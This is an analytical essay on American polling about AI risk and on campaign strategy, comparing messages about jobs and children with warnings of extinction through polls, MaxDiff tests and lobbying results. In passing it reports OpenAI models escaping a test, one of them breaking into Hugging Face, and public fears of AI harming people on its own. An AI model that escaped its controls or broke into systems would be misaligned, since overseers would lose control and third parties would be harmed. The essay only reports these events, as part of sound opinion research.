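| Answer | Know a great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
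| Not excited at all about AI | 36% | 24% | 28% | 54% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |
| Don't know enough to say whether they do | 27% | 36% | 50% | 69% |

Only 22% of those who said they knew hardly anything expected more good than harm, so people who know less do tend to be less hopeful. But strong concern rises with knowledge, from 31% to 50%. People rated their own knowledge, and some who claim to know a great deal may be wrong. Only about 200 people said they knew a great deal, so the figures in the first column are approximate.

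Formal education is also linked more to people's hopes about AI than to their fears. Eom and colleagues found that 48.3% of people who had finished at high school thought AI highly risky for society, as did 48.1% of those with a four-year degree. The share who thought it highly beneficial was 20.8% in the first group and 27.8% in the second. Trust in science was more strongly related to hopes, with 18% of the least trusting and 36.6% of the most trusting expecting large benefits, but it had no consistent relation to perceived risk. Teaching people about AI might therefore make them more hopeful about its benefits without making them less worried about its risks.

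Much of the public also knows about AI's everyday faults. In the same survey, 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounded definite, and about two-thirds rejected the idea that an internet connection stops it from making things up. These faults are reasonable grounds for caution, and a course on how AI works would confirm them.

People evidently worry about what AI will do to their children, their neighbours or the country as well as to themselves, so the rival view, that their worry comes from self-interest, also needs some care. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. White-collar workers were more concerned about their own jobs than blue-collar workers (32% to 22%), yet were more positive about AI's effect on daily life.

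Attitudes to the early internet offer one check on the argument, which some in the industry might make, that the public fears every new technology and then gets used to it. Yam compared AI with the internet in 1999, when about 40% of Americans were online. That year, 62% said they liked having access to so much information, and complaints were often about slow connections. She cautioned that the comparison is difficult because people chose to go online, whereas they may now deal with AI without knowing it. Wiblin added that people cannot opt out of losing a job to AI the way they could refuse to buy a smartphone.

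Lack of control and distrust of AI's leaders therefore seem at least as important as lack of information. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. The trend in Quinnipiac's polls is even harder to reconcile with the deficit view. In April 2025, 54% of Americans did not know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026 that had fallen to 46%, while the share who said these people did not represent them had risen from 37% to 47% and the share who felt represented had stayed at 5%.

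## How many people fear AI, and how many treat it as a priority

Depending on the poll, between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans fear or expect that AI will endanger humanity's survival. Opinion is unlikely to have swung that far in the year these polls cover. The pollsters asked different questions and offered different answer choices, and reporters added up the answers in different ways.

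### Five polls, five questions

The earliest of the five polls is a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025. YouGov, a British polling company, asked a related question of its own early in 2026. The Argument, an American magazine, polled voters that summer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), by the magazine's director of political data, discusses the results. The other two polls came out after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Quinnipiac University ran one, and the news site Politico commissioned the other, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes.

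| Poll | When and whom | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025, Americans | Whether AI will destroy humanity | Likely | 53% |
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March 2026, 2,177 adult citizens | "that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
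| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026, adults | That future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Politico's result depends heavily on which answers one counts. In its poll, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A reporter who counted only the first group could write that one American in six expects catastrophe. Counting the first two groups gives 37%, and counting all three gives 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds.

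Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could call that a moderate or even significant risk, but would answer no if The Argument asked whether extinction was likely. The 27% and the 63% may therefore reflect similar views, although The Argument polled registered voters in early summer and Politico polled all adults after a week of frightening news.

The gap between The Argument's 27% and Yahoo's 53% is harder to explain, because both are shares of people who thought the outcome likely. Perhaps some people who said AI would "destroy" humanity were thinking of a ruined civilisation or a life no longer worth living, whereas extinction means everybody dies. Nobody has tested this by asking similar groups the same question with each word.

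People's concern about a risk can also differ from how likely they think it is. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how likely each of nine possible causes of human extinction was, and how much each concerned them. The figures for AI were close, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to end the human race and 46% concerned about it. But 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to do so, and only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may expect such an end without dreading it. It is also common to worry about something that will probably never happen, such as a house fire.

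Quinnipiac's question produced the highest figure, and it is the easiest to agree with. Respondents needed only some concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. A 2023 YouGov poll used similarly mild wording, and three-quarters or more of both Democrats and Republicans agreed that AI "could someday pose a threat" to humanity's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report. Half of the Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute (2025) thought it very likely that advanced AI would do humanity significant harm if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". People who expect proper safeguards could agree and still be calm about the future.

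Words like "someday" and "future" also leave the date open. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, from any cause, but only 18% thought this about the next ten years. Coxon and some of his former colleagues were talking about the next decade. A poll question without a date groups people who share that near-term fear with people who are thinking of the distant future.

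Naming a cause can also raise concern. In the same survey, before mentioning AI, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were concerned that AI would bring it about. The second figure should not be higher, since anyone worried about AI ending humanity is worried about humanity ending. YouGov's question of early 2026 avoids this prompt because it mentions only "a technology", but its 41% is not a measure of fear of AI, since some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

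Wording does not always matter so much. In 2023, YouGov asked its question about AI and extinction straight after one that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks". Critics suspected that the quotation had frightened people. A few days later, YouGov asked again without it and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was 46% both times. YouGov also split its sample randomly into thirds and gave each a different description of a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the description gave no arguments, 61% when it gave the signatories' fears and 60% when it gave both sides' arguments. Each third contained only about 330 people, so the test could have missed a difference of several points.

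The answers a poll offers can affect its results more than the wording of its question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, well below the 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac reported only how many people said more harm, said more good or gave no opinion. It also asked about people's daily lives, whereas Gallup asked about society.

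The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the result of the Politico poll it covers, which measured how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt. When YouGov (2026) asked in the spring how people felt about advances in AI, letting them choose as many feelings as they liked, 54% said they were cautious, 47% concerned and only 23% scared.

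### A grave belief with little weight

The Argument also asked voters to name their top two issues, and 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI, so most of those who named it must have had other reasons.

Jain's title overstates the result by saying that the quarter "don't care", because people who can choose only two issues may leave out one that matters to them. But the question does resemble an election, where people with many grievances have only one vote.

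Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. YouGov's spring survey suggests that people expect those effects to fall more on society than on themselves. 61% of respondents thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. 46% expected bad effects on society, and 28% expected bad effects on themselves.

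People may also give AI little weight because they see nothing they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving trucks to take his job. After mentioning *The Terminator*, he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Voting may not seem much help either. In a September AP-NORC poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Someone who cares greatly about AI but thinks both parties would handle it badly has good reason to vote on another issue.

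Some people may not hold the belief very firmly. In 2023 one American in ten told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction it listed, including alien invasion. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides better evidence that opinions on AI are unsettled. The center surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 answered both times. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Many people had evidently moved up or down the scale within four months, even though the overall result hardly changed.

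Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the harm becomes real, and compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. The Argument's poll hints at the same pattern for AI. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

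In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the two rounds, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. People can see a data centre and attend planning meetings about it, and it may affect their electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another poll from early 2026, in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves and 21% named job losses. Opposing a local data centre doesn't mean that someone will vote on AI, but the Annenberg results suggest that opinion shifts when AI arrives in people's own area, even if their beliefs about its effect on the country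 stay the same.

### September 2026 as a test

Researchers can see whether a burst of news changes opinion if someone asked the same question before and after it. The Annenberg surveys are a useful baseline because they show that views of AI's overall effect were steady in the first half of the year, so a large jump in the autumn would have stood out. Surveying the same people a third time would be the best test.

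The London firm Public First began interviewing for Politico's poll on 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% preferred to continue for the benefits.

In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Many commentators voiced that suspicion in September, but a minority of the public shared it. The poll made people choose between the two explanations, although both can be true. People can also believe that an executive fears his own product without trusting him to be in charge of it. In Quinnipiac's poll later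 that month, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development without stopping it. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause, but some of them would probably have preferred a slowdown had Politico offered one. When Quinnipiac included slowing down among four options on the pace of development, 47% chose it, and only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

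Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Despite weeks of news about escaped models, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. So some of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may have been thinking of people using AI to help build a weapon or carry out an attack, rather than an AI takeover.

None of these figures shows that the news changed anything, because most have no earlier figure to compare with. For example, the results CBS News (2026) published from a May poll covered jobs, companies' motives and government policy, but not AI harming people. Quinnipiac did ask one question both before and after 8 September. In March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did, which Quinnipiac called "little changed".

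That is evidence that the public did not turn against AI in general, but it is weak evidence about how the news affected opinion. Six months passed between the two polls, and during the summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, so opinion could have moved one way and then the other. The question is also about daily life, so people might have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

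Two polls about the pace of AI were taken closer together, but by different pollsters. In late July, 63% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, and 24% said the pace was about right. In the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Unease about the pace may already have been too high to rise much. A Fox News poll had put the share who were uneasy at 59% in January.

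Other evidence suggests that concern was rising. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The figure for Gallup's harm question had also risen, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, although it had been 40% in 2023. Most likely, concern was already growing during 2026, and September's news added to some fears, especially of the worst outcomes, without making people noticeably more pessimistic about AI in daily life.

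Any such effect may not last, because concern faded after an earlier alarm even as AI became more capable and more widely used. Comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare, according to Our World in Data, a British research site, but YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. That fell to 43% by November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and to 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website.

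It is unknown whether the busiest month of AI news so far raised the share of voters who chose AI as a top issue above 6%. No poll since 8 September seems to have repeated The Argument's question about top issues, and there seem to be no figures on whether AI changed anybody's vote in that November's midterm elections. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 91% told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important. But neither question made people choose between AI and other issues, as The Argument's did.

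### Whether the public is as divided as the coverage

The public is less polarised than stories about doomers and boosters might suggest. Few Americans side with the boosters, with only 2% in YouGov's July poll and 8% in the AP-NORC poll saying that AI was advancing too slowly. Views of the danger are more spread out. In Politico's poll, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain and 22% saw a very small risk or none, but more people chose "moderate" or "significant" than chose those two extremes together.

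Political parties divide Americans more clearly, though on most questions the difference is one of degree:

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on the country | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026 | 68% | 56% |
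| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk to humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| Development should pause | Politico, September 2026 | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| Government policy will make sure that people use AI appropriately | CBS News, May 2026 | 20% | 52% |

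Most people in both parties want more regulation and a slower pace, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call extinction from AI almost certain. The widest gap is in views of the government, and probably has as much to do with who was president as with AI. The parties' other differences are often about what to do. Republicans were more likely to want the government to prioritise economic growth and competition with China, while more Democrats wanted it to limit harm to the environment.

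AI divided Democrats and Republicans less than other subjects did in early 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports how many people thought Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with about 75 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The researchers suggest that AI may be too new for the parties to have taken fixed positions.

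Liberals and conservatives may be starting to differ in how much they fear AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals had become more worried, while conservatives' concern had barely changed. Trump's dismissal of such fears may have kept conservatives calm, or liberals may have come to distrust a technology whose makers were close to his administration, but the figures don't show which.

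Opinion on regulation may be less prone to this kind of division. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that most voters in each party prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the institute campaigns on AI safety and off switches have no organised opposition. Quinnipiac asked a harder question, whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% also said yes.

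## Whether to speak of jobs and children or of extinction

Campaigners who want stricter rules on AI need to reach people who already fear it but care more about other issues. Some would start with jobs and children, because most people already worry about both. Others would say outright that AI might kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues, who make the fullest case for starting with jobs and children, think the danger of extinction is real and want laws that reduce it. The two sides mostly disagree about what persuades people and which laws to ask for.

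### Why people may turn away from talk of extinction

The four co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. In November 2025 they argued that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and they gave three psychological reasons.

One reason people may dismiss warnings of extinction is that they avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, a reminder of death makes people cling to the beliefs they already hold and play down whatever threatens them. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, might therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss the message.

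People also underestimate anything that keeps doubling. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The eighth square needs only 128 grains, but the 64th needs more than nine quintillion. AI that helps build better AI might improve in a similar way. Someone who expects the early pace to continue will find a rapid takeover scenario unrealistic, and even well-educated people who know about this bias tend to have it.

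People engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and they can do that more easily with the death of a child than with an AI takeover. Vivid cases also make a danger seem more common than it is, because people judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of an example.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiments showing these effects in messages about AI. The argument about death also fits their own advice badly, since the story they consider most powerful is the suicide of Adam Raine. They also list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that succeeded in moving the public. They attribute its success to people still remembering the bombed cities of the Second World War. But the film was American, and few of its American viewers can have lived in a bombed city. It may have worked because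 it showed what would happen to particular people in Kansas.

Their other early evidence comes from Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is relative to other terms and to its own peak. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and hardly moved during the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news of three deaths: a Belgian man's in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III's in 2024, and Raine's in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero until they rose alongside searches about Raine's death.

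People who want to read about a suicide in the news will search for "AI suicide", while those worried about extinction may type "superintelligence" or a person's name. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" is better evidence, because nobody needs that phrase to find the Raine story. However, attorneys general from many American states wrote to AI companies about children's safety that same summer, so some of those searches may have come from people following the politics.

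Surveys also do not show clearly whether the warnings had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay by a technology entrepreneur, cites a fall from 67% to 36% in two years in the Seismic Foundation's survey. These findings are compatible only if they come from different survey questions.

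### Eighteen messages, fifteen choices

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, region, education and vote in 2024.

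This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, makes people choose between messages. When people rate messages one by one, they often give high marks to nearly all of them, which makes the messages hard to rank.

Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats. For 1,063 respondents that makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,543 for each of the 18 messages. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide the result by the number of showings. The counts in this table are invented:

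| Message | Showings | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Picked as neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,543 | 1,240 | 531 | 1,772 | (1,240 − 531) ÷ 3,543 = +0.20 |
| B | 3,543 | 886 | 886 | 1,771 | (886 − 886) ÷ 3,543 = 0 |
| C | 3,543 | 620 | 1,152 | 1,771 | (620 − 1,152) ÷ 3,543 = −0.15 |

A message scores zero when people pick it as best exactly as often as they pick it as worst, which does not mean that it had no effect on them. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the 18 scores always average about zero, however good or bad the messages are. Even if each of the 18 messages led nearly everyone who read it to sign a petition, some would still score below zero.

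In the real test, messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests the theme works however a campaigner words it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

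The order varied somewhat by age and politics. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Trump voters were among the few groups drawn to messages about weapons. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that it did worst in every demographic group.

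### From a ranking to a strategy

Each message was shown about 3,543 times, so chance would move its score by only about 0.02 either way, or somewhat more because each person answered many times. The choice of wording creates much more doubt. One of the three mental health messages, the story of someone whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. The other two averaged zero. With a different third message, mental health might have ranked higher, and the same could be true of existential risk.

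The order of the themes also doesn't quite fit Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that people respond to tangible risks in their own lives and not to abstract or distant ones. Messages about an attack using weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, though hardly anyone has experienced such an attack. People can picture a weapon, so perhaps the messages on existential risk did badly because they were vague and not because they were about extinction. To find out, researchers would have to test vague and detailed messages about the same danger.

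Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that a movement focused on catastrophic risks might be counterproductive. The ranking cannot show that, because everyone in the test saw a message. Readers of the lowest-ranked message might still have become more willing to act than people who had read nothing. The test also recorded only which messages people found compelling, not whether they acted on them. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, which the ranking does not show. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

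All four co-authors work for organisations with an interest in how to run campaigns, so they have practical knowledge but also a reason to find that the right message works. They ran the test in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test and almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction front-page news. People who found extinction far-fetched then may have felt differently by September 2026.

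### Tests that assign messages at random

Only a randomised experiment can show whether a message changes people. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran one in March 2026. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding application, describes a plan to divide participants in each of two countries into eight groups, ask what they intended to do, and give them a chance to act, such as by signing a petition. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on job losses by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. The table compares these two designs with the MaxDiff test and Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments.

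| Study | Participants | What people read | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | Everyone saw messages on a mix of themes | Which messages people found most and least compelling |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults, March 2026 | Different groups read about different harms | Willingness to act, and signatures on a real petition |
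| Menon and Zhang | Americans, March 2024 | Three groups read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060; a fourth got no date | Worry about jobs and views on government safety nets |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons, 2024 | Headlines about extinction, present harms or benefits, or nothing | Ratings of how far AI could cause each kind of harm |

Social Change Lab's results support Trippenbach and colleagues on extinction. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index scores harms relative to each other. If so, the 14 doesn't show that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that reading about extinction put anyone off.

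The American test had left out the theme that won in Britain, the water and electricity that data centres use. A campaigner who knew only the MaxDiff results would have led with jobs. Rankings like these depend on which themes researchers include, as well as on the country and the month. The lab noticed that anger about children's safety surged in people's written answers during a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people had used to make fake nude pictures.

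By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is much better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure combines all participants, so it does not show whether those who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. The lab also warned in its funding application that messages that work in an experiment may fail to mobilise people outside it.

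The entrepreneur's essay argues that the same pattern holds outside the laboratory. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that the essay treats as a protest about extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes far less effort than marching. The march was also a poor test of the extinction message. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, organised it with Pull the Plug, which is more concerned with present harms, and that marchers often brought up data centres and water.

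Transformer also reports research by Social Change Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. The harm that frightens people most may therefore differ from the one that gets them to act. Residents can go to a planning meeting about a data centre, but it is harder for them to know what to do about military drones.

Menon and Zhang's experiment gives reason to doubt that the jobs theme works by itself. Their text described experts predicting that machines could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. People who read that this would happen soon were slightly more worried than the others, but their views on government safety nets did not change significantly. Menon called such beliefs "stubborn", according to UC Merced. The experiment varied the date and not the theme, so it provides little evidence on whether talking about jobs works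 better than talking about something else. It does suggest that telling people a danger is close may not alarm them much, and campaigners who warn of extinction within a decade also depend on that kind of urgency.

### The case for saying it outright

Groups that speak openly of extinction do not base their case mainly on message tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Soares leads, thinks candour is itself persuasive. Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed, which invites them to treat the belief as shameful too. They are more likely, it says, to give a serious hearing to someone who calls extinction an obvious and serious threat. Soares wants more people to say what they believe, especially those who work in AI policy.

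Being open about fears of extinction may also protect a campaigner's reputation. Suppose a campaigner who has this fear talks publicly only about children and chatbots for two years, and a reporter then finds their old blog post about superintelligence. Parents who joined the campaign may feel used.

MIRI's other argument concerns the remedy. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says the institute wants major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until they understand it far better. PauseAI wants a "global pause on frontier research" until developers know how to build powerful AI safely. A father who has read about Adam Raine has good reason to demand age checks and a procedure for users in crisis, but no obvious reason to demand that laboratories stop training new models, which only the extinction argument supports. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* says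 the institute accepts that its measures may not be universally popular but thinks it helps to have them in the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as open to discussion.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, applies the same approach to politicians. Its staff began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked each one to support a public statement about the risk. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the aim was to build "common knowledge". An MP who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, but can see that others share the concern once dozens of colleagues have signed. García Martínez describes the method as "clear, honest, and direct engagement" in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

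PauseAI's British branch uses plain talk about future AI to recruit members. *One year of PauseAI UK* argues that convincing more of the public is not what the group does best, because other organisations spend far more on it and because progress in AI will itself bring in new members. By presenting itself as focused on future risks, the group attracts people who already worry about them. This strategy is reasonable even given the MaxDiff results. In the invented table, message C has the lowest score, but people picked it as the best of four 620 times. A small protest group may need only the people who chose that message, while a campaign that wants to change how millions vote has to care about the average score.

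### What direct warnings have achieved

ControlAI has the most to show for speaking directly about extinction. By its own count, in its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and more than 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition. It also claims to have prompted two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills, which individual members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

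These are public acts by named people, so they are stronger evidence than survey answers. But ControlAI did not brief a comparison group about jobs or children, so nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed a statement about those instead. Politicians who agree to a meeting may also be more open to the subject than those who decline. And a private briefing, usually from two staff members who can answer questions, is very different from a sentence on a poster. The entrepreneur who thinks extinction is the wrong message for the public still praises ControlAI for using it with parliamentarians.

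*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of ordinary listeners at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI might cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, such as that chatbots trained on human writing may already understand human values fairly well. The audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

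Kestin and Soares asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. People new to the subject were the most likely to raise theirs. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

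The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the audience's median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not ask them to assume companies would be unimpeded. The study had no control group, and people answered within minutes of hearing a persuasive speaker who was also a co-author. Still, these results do not fit well with the theory that people shut out messages about death. After an hour of hearing that everyone might die, a majority of newcomers thought it more likely. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that most of the public would never have bought the book or gone to the talk.

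A shorter message may also work on some people. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. These changes may not last, since they were reported straight after reading one article. Neither Wilson nor Kestin and Soares compared messages about extinction with messages about jobs or children, so neither study shows which persuades more people.

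Direct warnings can also backfire. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war in its statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests that such comparisons may annoy people who care strongly about the other threats or find the comparison far-fetched, although the data did not clearly show that this had happened. A reader who replied to the entrepreneur's essay thought the arguments about extinction were wrong, and would join a movement about the harms that AI visibly causes now but not one that was only about extinction.

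### A catastrophe people can picture

Several tests suggest that campaigners can combine a concrete message with one about catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the American research firm Engagious ran dial tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes scripts that began with present worries such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation.

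In the first round, the script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details emerged of how OpenAI's escaped model had broken into Hugging Face, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of that incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to them, though it had sounded like conjecture in July.

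This is useful evidence about why people dismiss warnings. The first script relied on people trusting powerful men, whereas the second described an event. But Engagious also made other changes between the scripts. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had failed because users did not think it applied to them, with the claim that AI was "dehumanizing". It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, after which participants brought up *The Terminator* and other films themselves. Engagious gave no scores for either round and never tried a script that began with catastrophe, so the tests cannot show that campaigners need to begin with jobs and children.

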